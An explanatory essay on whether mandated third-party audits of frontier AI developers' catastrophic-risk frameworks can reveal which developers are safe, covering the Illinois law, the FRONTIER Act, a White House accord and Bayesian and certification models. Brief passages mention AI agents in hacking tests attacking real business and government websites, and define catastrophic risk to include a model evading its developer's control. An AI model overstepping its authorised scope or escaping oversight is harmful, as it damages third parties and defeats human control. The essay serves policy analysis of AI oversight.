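# Audits of frontier AI developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures: do they show which developers are safe?

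## What developers disclose and who wants it audited

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five publish documents on how they assess and limit the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. Since 2024, US lawmakers have tried several times to make such companies hire outsiders to check what they do and what they publish.

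An audit of this kind could change outsiders' beliefs in two ways. It could lead to sorting, a change in beliefs about which developers are safer than others. It could also lead to reassurance, a rise in confidence in developers generally, warranted or not. One effect can occur without the other. If every developer passes, the public may well become more confident in the industry but still have no way to tell which developers are safer.

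### The legal terms and the documents

American statutes and bills on frontier AI mostly use the same definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer is whoever trained it. The audit duties apply only to the larger frontier developers. Illinois, which has enacted such a duty, sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

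The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, classifies developers by both revenue and AI development spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes two tiers. "Large" developers have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

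State laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The Illinois definition, nearly identical to those of California and New York, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots and suicide fall outside this definition because they concern separate deaths, so even a thorough audit would not cover them if it were confined to catastrophic risk.

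The main document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Illinois will require it to cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, review before deployment and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, judged it the most detailed of the published frameworks. The policy sets thresholds and risk tiers, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and provides for outsiders to check whether the company follows its procedures and to review its risk reports. Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the policy's third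 version, from 2026, it will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

The transparency report, usually called a system card or model card, comes out with each new model and summarizes the developer's risk assessments and any outside testing. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can read that judgment, but Anthropic was assessing its own product against a threshold it had set itself.

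### What outsiders can already tell

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most convenient measure of how much readers can learn from public documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of that evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. The table gives overall scores and scores in the two domains closest to catastrophic risk, on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

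| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Publishes a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C or C+ (the index prints both) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes |
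| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Outsiders can sort the nine companies to some extent without an audit or privileged access. They can see that four have no framework and that three test for dangerous capabilities far more than the rest do.

The overall grade is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though, because it also covers things like watermarking and user privacy. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but scores above both in the two domains most relevant to catastrophic risk. The order of the top three companies also doesn't deserve much weight. Their overall grades are within 0.65 of a grade point of each other, and all three have the same grade for risk assessment. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

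The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the letters. The reviewers found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. No company had run a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm) on the flagship model under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers also commented on who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind has no clear decision-making authority on frontier safety, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker.

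All of this concerns what the documents contain, not whether they are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. For example, it cannot assess what developers spend on protecting model weights because they rarely publish it.

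There is some reason to doubt the assumption that developers' disclosures are truthful. The reviewers used lawsuits and press reports to compare whistleblowing policies with conduct, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest mismatch was at Meta, which had a reasonable written policy but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. This evidence covers only whistleblowing and does not show that any developer's biological-weapons testing is worse than disclosed. Outsiders mostly have no way to compare disclosures with conduct in that area.

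Proponents want auditors to fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, calls for outsiders with secure access to a developer's confidential information to check whether the company's safety and security claims are true and to measure its systems and conduct against the standards that apply to them.

### Audit requirements since 2024

California's SB 1047 was the first prominent attempt to require audits. It would have required developers of covered models to retain a third-party auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, warning in his veto message that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He was objecting to its focus on the largest and most expensive models rather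 than to the audit requirement, but critics of audits now make a similar complaint.

California's next law, SB 53 of 2025, requires only disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't require an outsider to check their compliance each year. The New York legislature reworked its RAISE Act along similar lines in 2026. That act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and doesn't require an audit either.

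Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which its legislature sent to the governor on June 26, 2026, and which became law in July. The law copies most of the California and New York template and adds an annual compliance audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it also sets conditions on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and on publication of the report. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, so the law has no track record yet.

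The federal bill came weeks after the Illinois vote. On June 4, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, as Saxena recounts in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On July 23 they introduced its catastrophic-risk provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a government license, for an ongoing adequacy assessment. This assessment would judge whether the developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough.

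In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. He also convened experts to advise by November on whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

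By then the companies had moved too. During 2026, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability had attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of the leading developers afterwards committed themselves to outside evaluation. On September 29 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of control in it:

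1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
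4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems in them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It creates no penalties or certification process, and it puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The signatories left open who counts as independent and what an auditor must test, and they did not promise to publish the results. Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the outsider in the third reports to the fourth. This arrangement might well improve a developer's conduct, but it gives the public very little basis for telling safe developers from unsafe ones, because people outside may hear about the audits only from the companies that underwent them. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

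That has not happened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. He had not signed on to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues compiled their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

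The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on third-party auditing, a clause aimed at laws such as the Illinois one. The outline that Trahan released on November 19 would instead let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not yet released the full text. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on December 4 about which ideas could make it into a final law.

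### What people expect from audits

Supporters expect audits to give outsiders justified confidence. In the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office of the FRONTIER Act (2026), Trahan said that "Americans deserve confidence" in how companies develop the most powerful models. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. Their support is weak evidence of what audits would show, since a company could welcome audits because it expects to look good in them or because it expects every company to. Critics fear that audits will create a false sense of safety. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,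 the California legislator behind both of that state's auditor bills, worries that companies will test models as a performance to reassure the public, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. That puts her closer to a third group, who think the value of audits depends on how they are designed. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this position, recommending audits for all frontier AI but warning that without high quality standards they could become a "checkbox exercise". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, also belongs to this group. He argues, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), that before lawmakers require an AI audit, they need to define what it would measure and against what standard.

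## How much a verdict should change what outsiders believe

A pass from an auditor is evidence that a developer is safe only if an unsafe developer would have been less likely to get one. Supporters think audits will justify confidence, critics think they will create false confidence, and each side could be right about some audits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps distinguish audits that justify confidence from those that create false confidence.

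### Bayes' rule for a pass or a fail

Suppose outsiders believe that 40% of developers have inadequate safeguards but don't know which ones. An auditor examines each developer and announces a verdict, pass or fail. The strength of that verdict as evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of the verdict for a developer with adequate safeguards, divided by its probability for a developer with inadequate ones. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

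odds of adequacy after the verdict = odds of adequacy before it × likelihood ratio

Here the odds before the audit are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 and outsiders learn nothing. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more they learn.

In a made-up example, a lenient auditor passes 99% of adequate developers and 90% of inadequate ones, while a strict auditor passes 95% of adequate developers and 30% of inadequate ones. Both audit the same 1,000 developers, of which 600 are adequate and 400 are not. The lenient auditor passes 594 adequate developers and 360 inadequate ones, so about 38% of the developers it passes (360 of 954) are inadequate. The strict auditor passes 570 adequate developers and 120 inadequate ones, so about 17% of the developers it passes (120 of 690) are inadequate.

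| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate developers that pass | 99% | 95% |
| Inadequate developers that pass | 90% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Chance of inadequacy after a pass | 38% | 17% |
| Share of all developers that fail | 5% | 31% |
| Chance of inadequacy after a fail | 87% | 90% |

A pass from the lenient auditor should barely change what outsiders believe, since it lowers the chance that a developer is inadequate only from 40% to 38%. When the lenient auditor fails a developer, that developer is inadequate 87% of the time, almost as often as when the strict auditor does. Anyone who judged the two auditors only by whether the developers they failed deserved it would therefore rate them about equally, even though the lenient auditor catches only 40 of the 400 inadequate developers and the strict auditor catches 280.

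Repeating the lenient audit adds little evidence that a developer is safe. If each year's verdict were independent of the last, a developer would need about twelve passes in a row from the lenient auditor to provide as much evidence as one pass from the strict auditor. In practice it would probably need more, because an auditor who follows the same procedure every year will tend to miss the same problems.

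### Sorting, reassurance and discipline

An audit can sort developers by safety only if its verdicts differ. If one developer passes the strict audit and another fails it, outsiders should put the chance of inadequacy at 17% for the first and 90% for the second. But if both pass, even a strict audit hasn't sorted them. This holds even if outsiders started with different views of the two. Suppose they thought one developer was 20% likely to be inadequate and the other 60%. A pass from the strict auditor lowers those figures to about 7% and 32% but leaves their order unchanged.

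Bayes' rule implies that, before the results come in, a rational audience can't expect an audit to make it more confident on average, unless the audit also changes how developers behave. With the lenient auditor, outsiders end up at 38% for the 95% of developers that pass and at 87% for the 5% that fail. The average of those beliefs, weighted by how many developers get each verdict, is still 40%. The same is true of the strict auditor.

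Some results should still reassure outsiders. If every developer passed the strict audit, outsiders should lower their estimate for each one from 40% to 17%. But if they don't know whether the auditor was strict or lenient, they might also lower it to 17% after a lenient audit, when the evidence supports only 38%. Most of what critics call a false sense of safety fits this pattern, in which outsiders know the verdict but use the wrong likelihood ratio to interpret it.

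Even the safest developers may not want an audit that shows which developers are safer. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of research on product ratings, discusses why every cigarette manufacturer was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. Disclosure could have lowered demand for all of them. A leading AI developer could reason the same way if it thinks news of a rival's failure would frighten customers and lawmakers away from the whole industry.

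Discipline occurs when a developer improves its conduct because it expects an audit. Unlike the other two effects, it changes how safe developers are as well as what outsiders believe. If the prospect of an audit led so many developers to fix their safeguards that only 10% still had inadequate ones, outsiders who knew this would be right to feel much safer before reading any verdicts. Discipline can therefore make an audit worthwhile even when the published results don't distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones.

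### A test designed to win trust

This section has so far treated the auditor's pass rates as fixed. In practice someone chooses the test, and may choose it for its effect on the audience. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that choosing a test this way can persuade even a rational audience that knows how and why the test was chosen. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to developers that want the public's trust.

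Suppose the public thinks that 30% of developers are safe, and trusts a developer only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test the public trusts nobody. With a perfect test it trusts the 30% that are safe. Developers as a group can do better with an imperfect one:

1. The test passes every safe developer, which is 30% of the total.
2. It also passes 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Unsafe developers are 70% of the total, so this adds another 30%.
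3. Altogether 60% pass, and half of those are safe. A pass leaves belief at exactly 50%, just enough for trust.

A test meant to win trust for as many developers as possible would pass unsafe developers only until the public's belief that a passing developer is safe fell to 50%. Passing any more would push that belief below 50% and the public would trust no one, while passing fewer would deny some developers trust they could have had. Failing a safe developer would not serve this aim, so a fail proves that a developer is unsafe.

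The public gains nothing from this test. Without it, the public distrusts every developer and is right 70% of the time. With it, the public trusts only the developers that pass. It is then right about all of the 40% that fail and half of the 60% that pass, which is 70% again. A pass is still evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3, well above the lenient auditor's 1.1. So a test can change people's beliefs and still be useless to them, if its designer has made it just strict enough to get them to trust developers that pass.

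In this model, the public protects itself best by requiring more confidence that a developer is safe before trusting it. If the public required 75% confidence, the test developers would prefer could pass only one in seven unsafe developers. A public that already trusts developers is less protected, because developers then have nothing to gain from any informative test.

The model assumes that the designer knows no more than the audience when choosing the test, which is partly true of AI developers. Without human uplift trials on their flagship AI models, they may know little more than everyone else about how much those models help people cause harm. The model also assumes that the designer has full control over the test. Developers have had a good deal of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* says they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw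 on non-public information. An audit law would take away some of that control.

The assumption that fits worst is that the designer cannot distort or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think it reasonable where the law compels disclosure, or where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. They also show that letting the designer withhold results does not change the outcome if the audience knows which test was run and can verify whatever the designer reveals, because a rational audience treats silence as bad news. *Test Design*, a model of how sellers choose tests, covers the case in which a test may produce no result. A seller can then hide a bad result by claiming to have none, and buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result. Voluntary AI testing can closely resemble this case. Merely requiring developers to announce each outside test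 in advance would bring it closer to the drug-trial case.

### Why an auditor may reveal almost nothing

Auditors have their own interests, and private ones have to make money. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that sells its services to companies whose quality is hidden from buyers. He found that in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

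In a small example, three sellers have goods worth $0, $50 and $100 to buyers. Each seller knows what its own good is worth, but buyers don't, and they assume that any uncertified good is worthless. The certifier charges a flat fee.

- If it reveals each good's exact value, the seller of the worthless good won't pay anything. The most the certifier can earn is $100, by charging the other two sellers $50 each.
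- If it gives all three the same certificate, buyers pay $50 for a certified good, the average value. Each seller would pay almost $50 for the certificate, because without it the good would sell for nothing. The certifier earns almost $150.

Buyers learn nothing in the second case, but every seller still pays for a certificate because buyers would be suspicious of a company without one.

*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) sets out the strong assumptions behind this result in a general version of the model. Sellers know their own quality, goods sell for what buyers expect them to be worth, and the certifier announces its disclosure rule in advance and sticks to it. What buyers learn depends heavily on how the certifier charges. If it could charge according to the result, it could reveal every seller's quality and charge the three sellers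 $0, $50 and $100, for the same total of $150. With a flat fee, it has to group good and bad sellers together to maximize its profit.

After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers favoured flat upfront fees for credit rating agencies, because an agency that earns more from good ratings has a reason to inflate them. But Pollrich and Strausz show that a flat fee won't by itself make an auditor's reports informative, and that someone other than the auditor may need to decide what they contain. Their model leaves out the incentive to inflate ratings, so their result doesn't mean that flat fees are a mistake.

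AI audits differ from the market in Lizzeri's model, and the differences could make a verdict either less or more informative. Under a mandate like the one in Illinois, developers must buy an audit whatever it reveals, so an auditor could sell an uninformative one even if nobody distrusted unaudited companies. But a statute can also dictate what the report contains, whereas the certifier decides this in Lizzeri's model. The buyers in his model care about average quality, while people worried about a catastrophe care most about the worst developer. This may matter because in Quesada and Peyrache's extension of the model, *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, the certifier cannot increase the total gains from trade when buyers are indifferent to risk. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for researchers to apply economic results of this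 kind to AI evaluations, but cautions that evaluating AI may differ enough from other testing to need its own models.

*Coarse Grades* argues that a pass/fail label can give the public more information in total than exact scores, because more companies agree to take part. The voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances certifies only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures. The paper's argument is a decent one for coarse results in a voluntary AI scheme, but it has little force where the law requires every large developer to take part.

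### What competition among auditors changes

Competition could break the monopolist's scheme, and Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the seller of the $100 good pays almost $50 for a certificate that brings in $50, and so keeps almost nothing. If a rival certifier offered to reveal exact values for $20, that seller would switch and keep $80. The goods still carrying the vague certificate would then be worth only $25 on average, so the seller of the $50 good would switch too. Buyers would soon take the vague certificate as a sign of the worst goods.

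Competition among certifiers can also make ratings less reliable, because companies can shop around. Dranove and Jin call the effect of competition ambiguous. They report that in most models competing certifiers still do not fully disclose what they find, and that when companies can choose which ratings to publish, the published ratings can be biased even if every rating agency is unbiased.

To see how large this bias could be, suppose a developer can try three auditors as strict as the one described earlier, whose errors are independent, and publish only the best result. An inadequate developer then gets at least one pass 66% of the time, up from 30% with a single auditor, while nearly all adequate developers still get one. A published pass lowers the chance of inadequacy from 40% to about 30%, but outsiders who didn't know about the other attempts would think it had fallen to 17%. This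 can happen without any of the auditors doing anything wrong.

Outsiders also cannot count on the market to eliminate weak audits. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) presents a model in which noisy ratings can remain in wide use even though they contain little information, and over some range the certifier earns more as the noise increases.

### When every developer passes

If every developer passes its audit, the results alone don't show that the audit is uninformative, though it may well be. The lenient auditor passes 95% of developers when 40% of them are inadequate, and the strict auditor passes the same share when all of them are adequate. These two situations are very different for public safety.

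One estimate puts roughly five developers in the top tier of the federal bill. With five developers, the chance that all of them pass is 79% if two are inadequate and the auditor is lenient, and 77% if all are adequate and the auditor is strict. An observer who sees five passes has almost no basis for choosing between these explanations.

The result changes if the observer has independent reason to believe that two of the five developers are inadequate. The strict auditor would then pass all five only 8% of the time, against 79% for the lenient one. An observer who had considered the two kinds of auditor equally likely should now be about 91% sure that this one is lenient. So it can be reasonable to infer that an audit is empty because everyone passed, but this depends on outside evidence about the developers. The D- that the Future of Life Institute gave xAI for risk assessment is modest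 evidence of this kind. If an adequacy assessment soon passed xAI along with everyone else, and the company had changed nothing, that would be a reason to doubt the auditor, though not a conclusive one, because the grade rests mostly on public documents.

In some fields, outsiders can check ratings against what happened later, though even there it is hard. Dranove and Jin describe how Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, looked for hospitals with unusually high or low death rates. Because deaths were rare, the margins of error were wide, and Medicare could identify only 3% of hospitals as better or worse than normal. AI catastrophes are far rarer than hospital deaths, and waiting for enough of them to calculate an auditor's error rate would be unacceptable.

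Defenders of an audit that everyone passes usually argue that developers knew the auditor was coming and so fixed their safeguards beforehand. Economic theory gives this some support. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) model sellers who choose the quality of their products, and find that a certifier gives them more reason to produce good ones. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers had full information.

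But audits discipline developers only if inadequate ones have a real chance of failing. A developer's incentive to fix its safeguards depends on how much doing so lowers its chance of failing. With the lenient auditor, that chance falls from 10% to 1%, or 9 percentage points. With the strict auditor, it falls from 70% to 5%, or 65 points. A developer that cares only about money would therefore spend $100 million on safeguards only if failing would cost it more than about $1.1 billion under the lenient auditor, or about $154 million under the strict one.

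Current fines are far below either figure. Even if a failed audit in Illinois always led to the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, the threat would justify spending only $90,000 under the lenient auditor and $650,000 under the strict one. For companies as large as those the law covers, most of the incentive would have to come from other losses, such as departing customers, lawsuits or a delayed release.

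Anyone who argues that developers pass every audit because the threat of failing keeps them disciplined has to show that an inadequate developer would probably have failed and that failing would have harmed it. The verdicts alone don't show either. Better evidence would be a record of problems that auditors found and developers fixed before the final verdict, or a case in which a company failed an audit and suffered for it.

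## What the auditor is asked to decide

The lenient auditor in the earlier example missed most problems, so its passes were nearly worthless. Even an auditor that misses nothing can give worthless passes if the question it is asked has little to do with safety. A developer could pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework exactly, while another with safeguards strong enough to pass an adequacy assessment could fail the compliance audit for breaking some of its own strict rules.

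### The Illinois audit

Law firms disagree about what an Illinois auditor will measure a developer against. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) limits the audit to the act's framework requirements, and *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) limits it to the section of the law on frameworks.

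The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports DLA Piper. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section has the heading "Frontier AI framework" but covers more than the framework. Under it, a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
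- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results;
- regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

The rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. This is unfortunate, because the best public evidence that developers' conduct differs from their policies is about whistleblowing, and comes from the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

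The Illinois audit comes closest to judging safety through the ban on misleading statements. If a transparency report claims that a model gives no meaningful help to people trying to make biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10 has reason to ask whether the evidence supports that claim. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer can be wrong about its model and still comply.

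The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The statute requires explanations only for material deviations, although Levi and colleagues write that the auditor must explain "each deviation".

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied", "material" or, as DLA Piper points out, "internal controls". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run twenty tests before each release, but runs nineteen. An auditor who counts tests would probably find substantial compliance, but one who noticed that the missing test was the only one on biological weapons might not. If two developers hire auditors who read these words differently, the auditors' verdicts won't show which developer kept its promises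 better.

Outsiders could learn more from the assessment of internal controls than from the verdict. The assessment must cover whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of carrying out the framework and given them real power. Outsiders already know that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, but an auditor inside the company could find out how often they do and why.

The first audits may have little to examine, because the act's duty to have and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028, the same day as the audit duty. The rest of the act takes effect in 2027, so an auditor hired in January 2028 could review a year of transparency reports, but the law would have required the developer to follow its framework for almost no time.

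### The federal bill's two examinations

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains both kinds of examination. Its compliance audit copies most of the Illinois wording but is narrower, because it tests only whether the developer followed its own framework. The audit does not cover the bill's ban on knowingly false statements in transparency reports. For the largest developers, the bill adds an adequacy assessment by an IVO, a government-licensed private auditor.

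| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Above $50 million over 36 months | Above $5 billion over 36 months |
| AI development spending threshold | None | At least $1 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Yardstick | Section 10 of the act, including the duty to follow the framework | The developer's framework | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
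| Main finding | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

To fall into a tier, a company and its affiliates must meet both the federal revenue threshold and the federal spending threshold. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still avoid the adequacy assessment. If its revenue stayed below $50 million, it would also avoid the federal and Illinois compliance audits. King proposes letting either revenue or spending put a developer in the top tier. This seems right, since a model's capacity to cause harm doesn't depend on its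 developer's revenue.

The adequacy assessment covers models that a developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would work as a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO reports on the adequacy of the developer's measures, identifies failures and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
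3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.

Because the opinion covers actions the developer "intends to take", a favourable one can depend partly on promises. A reader would need to know which corrections the developer had already made. The bill requires the IVO to report within seven days if new information or a change in a model invalidates an earlier finding that the developer's measures were acceptable. The Illinois law has no equivalent requirement, so a verdict there could remain on a developer's website for months after a new model had made it obsolete.

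### Estimating an acceptable level of risk

The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural way to write this test is:

expected benefits > expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards

An IVO that applied the test literally would have to estimate at least four things:

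- How likely each kind of catastrophe is with the current safeguards, and over what period.
- How many people each would kill or injure and how much property it would destroy. The bill's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are only minimums.
- How likely the model's benefits are and how large, including benefits to people other than its paying users.
- How to compare deaths with dollars.

The IVO would also need a baseline. If a model disappeared and its users switched to a nearly identical rival, society would lose little of the benefit and might avoid little of the risk. The bill leaves open whether the IVO should count a model's total benefits or only those that people couldn't get elsewhere.

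Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and the IVO values a life at $10 million. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, so the model passes if the chance of such a catastrophe is below 0.2% a year. One IVO might put the chance at 0.01% and pass the model, while another might put it at 1% and fail it. Because there are so few human uplift trials, and developers' frameworks contain so few numerical thresholds, neither IVO would have much evidence to prove the other wrong.

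By the same arithmetic, an incident that killed 100 people would cost $1 billion, so a model expected to cause 19 such incidents a year would still pass. No regulator is likely to accept this, but the definition doesn't clearly rule it out.

Passing this test also does little to distinguish safer developers from more dangerous ones. In the example, a developer with a 0.1% chance of causing the million-death catastrophe and one with a 0.001% chance both pass, although the first is a hundred times more dangerous. A developer whose model brought $100 billion in benefits could pass with an almost 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. The basic comparison also doesn't show whether a developer has neglected a cheap safeguard, because benefits can outweigh the risk with or without it. An IVO could reasonably read "adequate to ensure" as requiring a wide margin of safety, and its recommended corrections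 could identify the missing safeguard. Outsiders would learn more from those details than from the overall conclusion.

The bill mostly leaves the method to others. An applicant for an IVO license would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were good enough and set minimum requirements for assessments. If those requirements were loose, two IVOs could reach the same conclusion by methods too different to compare.

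King thinks this flexibility is one of the bill's main strengths, because technical standards written into a statute today would soon be out of date. He is probably right about the statute, but regulators could still require all IVOs to report a short list of common measurements, which the regulators would update every year.

### Rules the developer wrote itself

A compliance audit avoids most of these estimates, but it gives the developer a large say in what counts as passing. Suppose one developer promises to run a human uplift trial before every major release and skips it once. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing" and, after a short meeting, runs no trial. An auditor would have to report a deviation by the first developer, probably a material one, but might find that the second complied fully, even though the first may well be safer.

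If this pattern were common, a pass could even be evidence that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Suppose again that 40% of developers have inadequate safeguards, and that 80% of adequate developers pass, because they write demanding frameworks and sometimes fall short, while 90% of inadequate developers pass with vague ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.89 in favor of adequacy, so it should raise the public's estimate that a developer is inadequate from 40% to 43%, while a fail should lower it to 25%. These rates are invented, and no one knows the real ones. But the example shows that even a perfectly accurate compliance verdict can mislead readers who don't look at what the developer promised.

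The Illinois General Assembly gave developers some reason to be vague. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for following a weak one. It only has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten required topics, and it doesn't have to set its risk thresholds at any particular level.

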